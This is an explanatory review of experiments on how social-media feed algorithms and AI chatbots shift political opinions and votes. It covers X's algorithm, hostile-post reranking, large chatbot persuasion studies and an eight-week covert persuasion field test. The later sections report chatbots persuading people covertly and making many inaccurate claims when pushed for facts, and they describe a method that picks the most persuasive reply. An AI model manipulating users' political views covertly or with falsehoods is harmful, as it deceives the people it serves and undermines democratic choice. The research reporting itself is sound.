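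A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the two effects differ. A better check is to compare the effects on the researchers' combined index of political attitudes. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. If turning it off had undone this, the index would have moved 0.12 SD back, but it moved 0.02 SD further in the conservative direction. Based on the published figures, the gap between the expected and actual change is nearly three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the Trump question alone, chance could account for the difference.

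Whether anyone changed sides depends on the question asked. Each person's score for priorities seems to have moved in steps of one third, so a 4.7-point rise would result if about one person in seven replaced one Democratic priority with a Republican one. Someone can start to worry more about inflation without changing their mind about how to deal with it.

The Trump result is closer to switching. The groups were alike on average at the start, so the 5.5-point gap means that, on balance, about one person in 18 answered differently than they would have on their old feed. But the measure appears to count only people who accepted every criticism of the investigations, for instance that they undermined democracy and aimed to stop Trump's campaign, so someone who already accepted most of the criticisms and then accepted the last one would count as changed.

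Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all the movement, and the effect on the Trump question was probably strongest among his loyal supporters. Many of them may have come to defend a politician they already liked. Belén Laspra, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), describes the result as a change in specific attitudes but not in people's underlying political identity.

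An average shift of 0.12 SD could involve many switchers or very few. If opinions form a single bell curve centred on the dividing line, moving everyone by 0.12 SD takes about 4.8% of people across it. If opinions instead form two equal camps, centred one unit either side of the line and each with a standard deviation of half a unit, the same shift takes only about 1.5% across, because few people are near the middle. The same average effect from a feed can therefore produce three times as many switchers in one community as in another.

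### Why the effect might last

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect lasted because it led people to follow new accounts. To see what the algorithm promoted, they asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, and political activists for 27.3% and 21.5%.

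People who turned the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. At the end of the experiment, the researchers looked at what these people would see on a chronological feed. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in that feed than for people who had never left the chronological feed, which implies a rise from about 15% of posts to about 24%. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those accounts. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, turning it off didn't change which kinds of accounts they followed.

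The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Among them, turning the algorithm on raised the share following at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, or about ten extra people. That seems too few to explain a 7.4-point shift in views of Zelensky, unless people who already followed such accounts also added more.

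Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feed, but they couldn't randomise whom people followed. Some users may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already shifted, which makes it hard to separate selection from influence. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the relative difference in what they saw was bigger. The conservative share of the political posts they saw was 5.4% on the chronological feed and 9.3% on the algorithmic one, compared with 52.4% and 54.2% for Republicans and independents. New posts seem to have had more effect on people who were already sympathetic.

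The people who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently for reasons the surveys didn't record. Most of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since Twitter had introduced one in 2016 and it was the default. If its effects were permanent, it would be odd for their opinions to shift again in 2023. The algorithm may have started to promote different accounts, or its effects may fade over years rather than weeks.

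### What switching a feed off can reveal

Experiments that turn an algorithm off compare people who have used it for years with similar people who stopped after years of use. To find out whether the algorithm has shaped users' opinions, researchers would have to compare them with people who had never used it. The two comparisons give the same answer only if the effect disappears soon after people stop using the algorithm.

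Turning off an algorithmic feed might not undo its effects on people's opinions. People keep following the accounts they found through it, as they did on X. They also remember what they learned, so someone who heard about a scandal from a recommended post still knows about it after the recommendations stop. Their friends usually remain on the algorithmic feed and keep posting about what they find there, which Iyer's primer lists among the researchers' own explanations for the Facebook results.

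Nyhan and colleagues may also have missed a small effect on Facebook. They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but the attitudes that changed on X changed by 0.08 to 0.12 SD.

People who leave a platform stop seeing both its recommendations and the accounts they follow there. If followed accounts matter, leaving should have more effect than turning off the algorithm, and some evidence suggests it does. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a 2018 experiment found that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, studied people who left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. It found lower net support for Trump in self-reported votes, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Any real effect could have come from changes in who voted as well as from people switching candidates.

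None of this shows that Facebook's algorithm had a hidden effect. It may have had very little effect, since it ranked different material for a different audience than X's algorithm did. An experiment on Facebook like the one on X, with people who had been using a chronological feed, would be a better test.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments on chronological feeds changed many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their experiment is reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) and, earlier, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hatred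 of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed.

In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 people completed the experiment. After three days with their normal X feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, while others had extra hostile posts from their own side added. Each group had its own comparison group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

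The two effects are similar in size, even though the feeds were changed by different amounts. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, while the other saw only 23% more. People may be more sensitive to an increase in hostility than to a decrease. But either effect could plausibly have been anywhere from near zero to over four degrees, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

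Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the site, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings towards the other party the day after the experiment ended, so it isn't known how long the change in those feelings lasted. That change also isn't a switch of sides, since a Democrat whose rating of Republicans rises from 20 to 22 is still a Democrat with a low opinion of Republicans.

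A week is a short time, and X is only one platform. Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- moving constructive posts up
- moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down
- replacing some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
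- replacing some political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value
- adding news from reliable sources across the political spectrum

Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. They also compare it with the 2.1-degree change in the earlier experiment, but that figure covers only feelings towards the other party.

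Such a small effect could be a fluke. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if the feeds had done nothing, there would still have been about a 40% chance of at least one result this strong, assuming the outcomes were independent. The estimated effect of all five feeds was to lower polarisation, which is reassuring, but they shared a comparison group and so aren't five separate tests. Only the feed that added news and the one that also moved toxic posts down were clearly effective on their own. The feeds had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

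Companies might not lose much by adopting feeds like these. Each day, people spent about 20 seconds less on Facebook, slightly less time on Reddit, and about 20 seconds more on X. But they reported somewhat worse experiences, especially with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes.

The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the participants probably still saw a lot of ordinary ranking. The extension also gave no one a reason to write different posts, because it changed only what the participants read. If a platform ranked every feed this way, politicians and journalists who wanted an audience would have a reason to post more constructively. Stray and colleagues expect this would make the effect larger. A platform that started to favour hostile posts would give them a reason to post more hostile content.

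## How far an AI can move people by arguing with them

A chatbot can answer a person's objections for as long as they continue the conversation, which a post in a feed cannot do. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, a few minutes of such conversation moved average opinion by about 2 to 15 points on a 100-point scale.

These averages don't show how many people changed sides. In an American presidential election, a chatbot won its candidate only one or two extra votes per hundred participants. On two policy questions, chatbots from late 2025 won over about 15 of every hundred people who had disagreed with them.

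### Arguing about 707 issues

In the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The study's three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so the number of individuals was 42,357.

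The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion 9.4 points towards the AI's stance, compared with the control group. Among people who initially disagreed with that stance, the effect was 15.2 points.

In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. Those conversations had moved people by about nine points, so this leaves a shift of three or four.

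A short written message produced much of the effect. Reading a 200-word AI-written message moved participants by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when the newer GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more. An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, so their estimate of a moderate advantage for conversation is probably more reliable.

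The choice of issues helps explain why opinions moved so far. For the first set of conversations, the researchers picked ten issues with moderate public support, so opinions had room to move in either direction. They drew most of the rest from a polling company's list of topics and from policy proposals generated by GPT-4o. Many participants had probably never thought hard about the proposal they discussed, which makes this a very different test from asking a committed voter to abandon a candidate.

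### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it can tailor its arguments to what it knows about a person. They gave some models the participant's opening opinion and reasons, and in some cases also their age, party and other details. This information added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. But models without it could still respond to what the participant typed, so the small difference doesn't show that tailoring is useless.

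Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Their most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so a group without much money could build a capable persuader.

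Of eight sets of instructions, the most effective told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two other approaches did worse than the simple instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, a technique that human canvassers use.

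Claims were less accurate when the models made more of them. Across the whole study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also predicted which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

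The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

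### Three national elections

People usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy proposals. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each participant then had three rounds of conversation with an AI randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates.

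An AI arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). An AI arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports a shift of more than two points. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the AI moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later.

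A smaller experiment suggests that the subject matters as much as the country. Lin and colleagues also had an AI argue with 501 people in Massachusetts about a local vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, and opinions moved by roughly 10 to 14 points. These were Americans in the same election season, so Americans aren't simply harder to persuade. In their replies to reviewers, published in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that people had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference.

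The same replies describe further tests in Canada and Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference in Poland, which fits the small gain in the British study. Forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence made it much less persuasive in both countries. But the instructions also banned critical thinking and reasoned argument, and one reviewer doubted that a model could say anything meaningful under such rules. The test shows that an AI is much less persuasive when it can't give reasons, but doesn't isolate the effect of facts.

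Sources differ on how much more persuasive AI is than advertising. AIhub describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Lin and colleagues say in their replies that the effects were not much larger than those of advertisements, particularly in the American election. Lisa Argyle (2025) reviewed both studies in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* and judged AI an effective but not extraordinary persuader.

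### From an average shift to a number of switchers

One of the reviewers asked Lin and colleagues how many people had switched sides, since a voter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed position. The average shift doesn't show this, because the number who cross the midpoint depends on where people start, as in the feed experiment on X, and also on how evenly the movement is spread among them.

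Suppose a group of voters all start on the same side, between 0 and 50, and an AI moves each of them 4 points towards the other side. Only those who start within 4 points of the dividing line will cross it. If the voters are spread evenly from 0 to 50, that is 4/50 of them, or 8%.

Now suppose most of them are firm supporters, with 90% starting below 20 and the other 10% spread evenly from 20 to 50. The share who cross is then 10% × 4/30, or 1.3%. The average shift is still 4 points, but only a sixth as many people switch.

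People are also unlikely to all move by the same amount. A 4-point average could come from 10% of the group moving 40 points while everyone else doesn't move, or from 8% moving 50 points. In the table below, the movers are drawn at random from the group, and the firm supporters in the last column are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

| How the average of 4 points arises | Switchers if the group is spread evenly | Switchers if 90% are firm supporters |
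|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 4 points | 8% | 1.3% |
| 10% move 40 points | 8% | 5.5% |
| 8% move 50 points | 8% | 8% |

When opinions in the group are spread evenly, the number of people who switch sides doesn't depend on how the movement is shared out. When most people are firm supporters, a few people moving a long way can produce up to six times as many switchers as everyone moving a little. But if only the firm supporters moved, by about 4.4 points each, the average shift would still be 4 points and nobody would switch sides.

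The same method gives a rough estimate of how many people might have changed sides in the British study. If everyone who initially disagreed had moved by the average of 15.2 points, about 30% of an evenly spread group would have changed sides, but only 5% of a group made up mostly of firm opponents. If 40% of the shift remained after a month, these figures would fall to about 12% and 2%. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report how many people crossed the midpoint, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

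Because the effects fade, it is also uncertain how many people stay on their new side. If 40% of an average effect remains, 40% of the people who moved may have kept their new opinion in full while the rest went back to their old one, or everyone may have kept 40% of the change. In the second case, many switchers will have returned to their original side. Someone who went from 48 to 52 and then lost 60% of that movement would end up at 49.6, on their original side but slightly less sure than before.

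### How many people changed their intended vote

Lin and colleagues responded to the reviewer using a different survey question, which asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The answers included each main candidate, a third party and not voting. This comes closer to measuring switching than a 100-point scale does, although moving from "not voting" to a candidate also counts as a gain.

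Among Americans who talked to the AI arguing for Harris, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). The AI arguing for Trump raised his share by 1.4 points (0.6 to 2.3). Both effects are small but probably real, since neither interval includes zero.

Not all of these gains came from people changing sides. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between Harris and Trump supporters in how much the AI raised its candidate's share. A Harris supporter who newly decides to vote for Harris hasn't switched sides, and was probably planning to stay at home or vote for a third party. The researchers suggest that the AI mostly persuaded opponents and mobilised supporters. A later section covers the effects on turnout. Probably about two in a hundred Trump supporters moved to Harris.

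The size of the figure also depends on the denominator. If half of the participants already intended to vote for Harris, a rise of 2.1 points in the whole group equals about 4% of the other half. The 4% figure leaves out people who already planned to vote for her, but it counts undecided people and non-voters as well as Trump's supporters.

Rand told the AFP news agency that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland had switched, as The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports. In the replies to reviewers, the figure of about 10 percentage points applies only to people who did not initially support the AI's candidate. Among all Canadian respondents, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with the AI that supported him, and the share intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the AI that supported him.

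The study's larger estimates compare two groups that the AI had pushed in opposite directions:

| Candidate | Gap in the candidate's vote share between the two groups | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 points | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 points | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 points | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 points | 4.5 to 14.4 |
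| Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 points | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each gap in the table adds the support a candidate gained from one AI to the support he or she lost because of the other. A campaign that used a chatbot unopposed should therefore expect a smaller effect than the table shows.

Some of the "one in ten" may also be survey noise. People who did not choose Carney the first time can only stay where they are or move towards him. If the figure comes from comparing their answers before and after the conversation, any switch to Carney caused by a careless answer or a passing mood would count as a success for the AI. The gaps in the table don't have this problem, because careless answers should be equally common in both groups. Those gaps still show a substantial effect in Canada and Poland, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

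Rand told Scientific American that the findings contradict the usual belief that political minds are extremely hard to change. This fits the Canadian and Polish results, but the American result is closer to the usual belief. It is similar in size to the 2.5% of users whom Poddar and colleagues saw change sides on vaccines, although the AI result came from one conversation and the vaccine figure covers a much longer period.

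### Testing the models of late 2025

Both studies used models released by the spring of 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested later models and used an outcome that comes much closer to counting people who switch sides.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 6,157 Americans and asked them whether they supported a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour, or cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Participants had to choose a side. A chatbot then argued against that side, while a comparison group saw something unrelated to politics. The final question allowed a neutral answer, which did not count as support.

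The table shows how many more people per hundred the chatbot won over, compared with the comparison group. It combines the two issues.

| Model | Opponents who came to support the policy | Supporters who turned away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 21 | 10 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 17 | 8 |

The first column is the most direct evidence of switching in any of these experiments, because it doesn't count opponents who only became neutral. The second column may include supporters who only became neutral. Across both directions, the effects ranged from 12 points for Grok to 19 for Claude. The estimates for individual models are imprecise. For example, the figure of 26 could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 37.

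These rates are many times higher than the American voting figures, but the study design made switching easier. Because the first question had no neutral option, people with no real opinion had to call themselves supporters or opponents, and such people are easy to move to the other side. The comparison group shows how many people would have switched anyway, but not how many of those the chatbot persuaded had held a firm view beforehand.

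An earlier experiment by the same team helps show how easily these opinions move. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared four slightly older models with a 30- to 60-second campaign video that argued for the tuition policy. The chatbots raised support by 20 points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5, about two-thirds as much. The conversations also took far more of the participants' time, typically running to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot.

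On the minimum wage, the chatbots reduced support by about 14 points. Chen and colleagues estimated that the corresponding advertisement, tested in a previous study, had an effect of about 6 points after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. This comparison is weaker than the one on tuition because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the advertisement or the chatbots in the same experiment.

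The results also complicate the idea that facts make an AI persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instructions as the British study and found no overall benefit. The instructions increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 points to 20, but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20 to 11. When GPT-5 chose its own approach, it often urged people to take a practical step, such as contacting a politician, and opinions changed more in conversations where it did this more. That doesn't prove that the urging worked, since a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds. Opinions changed less in conversations where the chatbot rebutted the participant more, perhaps because it mainly rebuts people who aren't being persuaded.

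Companies train each new model differently, so advice about what makes an AI persuasive may soon be out of date. All the models in the table date from 2025, so their scores are better read as a minimum for what AI can do.

### Would it work outside a survey?

Participants in all these experiments knew researchers were studying them, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The shift of two to four points in the American election is small enough that this could explain much of it.

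Politeness explains the larger effects less well. The aim of the conversation should have been about equally obvious whether or not the AI used evidence, yet the share of Canadians intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the AI could use facts and only 2.5 when it couldn't. In the British study, two versions of GPT-4o had the same task, but one was clearly more persuasive. For politeness to explain these differences, participants would have to be more eager to please when the argument was better, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. The effects that remained after a month are also evidence against mere politeness, although people may remember what they said before and try to be consistent.

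Accounts differ on what participants in the election experiments knew. Nature Asia (2025) says they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues, quoting their own methods in the peer review file, say they told participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. Many participants probably worked out what the AI was doing once it began to praise one candidate.

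Still, describing the AI as neutral may have made people more willing to listen. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that, in conversations about economic misconceptions, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. A chatbot that openly belonged to a campaign might therefore persuade people less than the one in the experiments. Knowing that an AI wrote the argument seems to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), AI-written messages moved policy views by 9.7 points, with no significant difference between those labelled as AI-written and those labelled as human-written.

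The participants were also unusual in having signed up for paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that weighting their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the results, and that the same messages tend to work best on paid volunteers and on representative samples. This defends their comparisons between models and methods well, but it defends the 9.4-point average less well, because the same messages could work best in both samples while moving one twice as far as the other. Lin and colleagues accept that people who choose to take part in studies involving AI may be easier for an AI to persuade. Their data are consistent with this, as the effects were larger among people who trusted AI and smaller among those most involved in politics, though present in both groups.

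Of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions in the American election experiment, 2,306 finished. Lin and colleagues found that people were no more likely to drop out when the AI argued for one candidate than for the other, which makes the comparison between the two groups more reliable. But people who dislike arguing with machines may have left both groups at the same rate, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it would be with the general public.

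The researchers measured most of the effects within minutes, and Chen and colleagues did not follow up with their participants. When the other teams followed up, between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained. By then, the British participants had been given an explanation of the study, which may have made them discount what the AI had told them, so the effect of an undisclosed attempt could last longer. Nobody checked how people voted. Lin and colleagues explained the experiment to participants before election day to avoid influencing the result, and they acknowledge that they know only what participants said they would do.

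Participants' attention may be the hardest thing to reproduce outside a survey. British participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. However, they had already set the time aside. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI in ordinary life, and the next section describes an eight-week field experiment that bears on this. Lin and colleagues see a particular difficulty for campaigns, because the voters who moved most supported the opposing candidate and are the least likely to open the campaign's chatbot.

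## What people meet in ordinary chatbot use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers choose a political topic and pay people to discuss it. Outside a study, people usually open a chatbot for help with something else, and politics may never come up. A field experiment published in November 2026 tested a persuasive chatbot under these more ordinary conditions, and average opinion had barely moved after eight weeks.

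### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- a chatbot that argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

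Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. A two-choice question about the policy comes close to measuring switching. The effects on that question were 1 and 21 percentage points, a net switch of about one person in a hundred after covert persuasion and about one in five after the open conversation.

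The open conversation's 21-point effect shows that participants' views were far from fixed. This is in line with the results of Chen and colleagues (including Kalla), whose chatbots won over 17% to 26% of people who had opposed a policy.

The covert effect is small enough that it could be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and we compare only their final answers, chance could move the estimate by about 0.085 SD in either direction, so the true effect could be as high as 0.12 SD. Allowing for each person's starting view would narrow this range. An effect of 0.12 SD would be only a third of the open conversation's effect, though it would match the shift that X's algorithm produced in about the same time.

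Timing may explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had little time to fade, while some of the covert arguments may have come up weeks earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would still have been about 0.14 SD a month later, four times the covert chatbot's effect.

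### Did people resist the argument or seldom meet it?

People may have read the covert arguments and rejected them. Or most people may never have mentioned the policy, which would have given the chatbot no chance to argue. The average effect can't distinguish between these explanations, because it equals the share of participants who met the argument multiplied by its average effect on them. Many combinations produce 0.034 SD:

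| Share who met the argument | Average effect on those people | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 SD | Almost twice as large |
| 10% | 0.34 SD | About the same |
| 25% | 0.14 SD | Two-fifths as large |
| 50% | 0.07 SD | One-fifth as large |
| 100% | 0.034 SD | One-tenth as large |

The top row is unlikely, since a passing remark should not be more persuasive than a whole conversation. Earlier experiments help to judge the other rows. In the British study, reading a single AI-written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Two-thirds of 0.36 SD is 0.24 SD, and if 40% of that remained a month later, each person who had met one covert argument would have moved by about 0.10 SD. About a third of participants would then need to have met one to produce the observed average. This estimate is rough, because the British messages concerned other issues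 and the true covert effect could be zero or several times larger.

Hiding the chatbot's persuasive purpose probably didn't weaken its arguments and should, if anything, have helped. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure with 60 British policy stances, chosen mainly because chatbots had been especially persuasive about them in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and gave its instructions word for word. Disclosing the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive.

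People also seem to resist an AI less than they resist another person. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Exercise is a much less sensitive subject than politics, but the result gives no reason to expect people to resist a chatbot unusually strongly.

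It therefore seems more likely that participants rarely saw the covert arguments than that they resisted them. They may also have seen the arguments and ignored them. Someone who wants help with a tax form has little reason to think much about two sentences on whether the tax is a good idea, while participants in a survey experiment have agreed to discuss the tax.

If people seldom encountered the arguments, a chatbot that favoured one side on many issues would have more chances to influence them. So would a chatbot that brought up politics unprompted, though it might annoy people who wanted help with something else. Kalla tested neither kind of chatbot, and concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

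A one-point effect could still matter if it always favoured the same side. Kalla's covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of the policy would largely cancel out. A company that wanted one side to win would push everyone the same way. If half of its users disagreed with that side and 1% of them switched, 0.5% of all users would change sides and the margin would move by one point. An election result would move that far only if every voter used the chatbot and votes changed as easily as views on an economic policy.

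### Campaigns that have to find an audience

A campaign has a harder task than a company whose chatbot people already use, because it must first get voters to start a conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded using AI, compared with $100 using traditional methods. The arguments cost very little to generate, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is modest.

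A few campaigns tried text-message chatbots in the 2026 American midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS News report on one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. If the chatbot gained two votes for every hundred people who replied, as the one arguing for Harris did in the 2024 experiment, the campaign would gain 34 votes. The real number could be lower if the people who replied were mostly supporters already.

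Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of campaign spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots because an advertisement can't answer objections, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The low reply rate is more informative because it directly measures how few people entered the conversation.

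### How many people ask AI about elections

People may also raise politics with a chatbot themselves. Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election-related information range from 8% (Pew Research Center) to 40% (the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center), according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University. The project attributes the range to differences in how surveys ask the question.

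Small differences in the wording of a survey question can have a large effect on the answers. A man who once asked ChatGPT what time his polling station closed would probably say yes if asked whether he had ever used AI for anything to do with an election, but no if asked whether he used chatbots to learn about candidates. The timing of a survey matters too. Pew published its figure in June 2026, months before the midterms, and people have more reason to look up candidates as an election approaches.

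People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. In another Pew survey, 65% of Americans said they at least sometimes saw AI-generated summaries in search results. Someone who reads the summary above the search results for a candidate's name has received election information from an AI, but may not think of it that way. The 8% and 40% figures may therefore both leave out many people who received such information without asking a chatbot.

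None of these figures measures how much time people spend talking to chatbots about politics. In a survey of whether people have ever used AI for election information, one question about postal votes counts the same as an hour's argument about immigration. Even if the 40% figure is right, long political conversations with chatbots could be rare.

Looking up information is the main use of generative AI in France, according to a 2026 survey cited in Badouard's *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* (2026). That includes information of any kind, so it doesn't show how many people will consult a chatbot before the first round of the presidential election on 18 April 2027. Badouard notes that research since the 1950s, including later work by Lazarsfeld, has repeatedly found that the media have limited direct influence on people and that their social groups influence them more. Chatbots may differ because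 they can hold long-running personal exchanges, but Badouard takes experiments to suggest that their influence comes more from how they select and present information.

### Answers that lean towards the user

ChatGPT's memory feature can use information stored from earlier conversations to tailor its answers. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project tested how memory affects the political information ChatGPT gives. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension used each person's account to ask ChatGPT questions written by political scientists. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news, and others were requests for voting advice.

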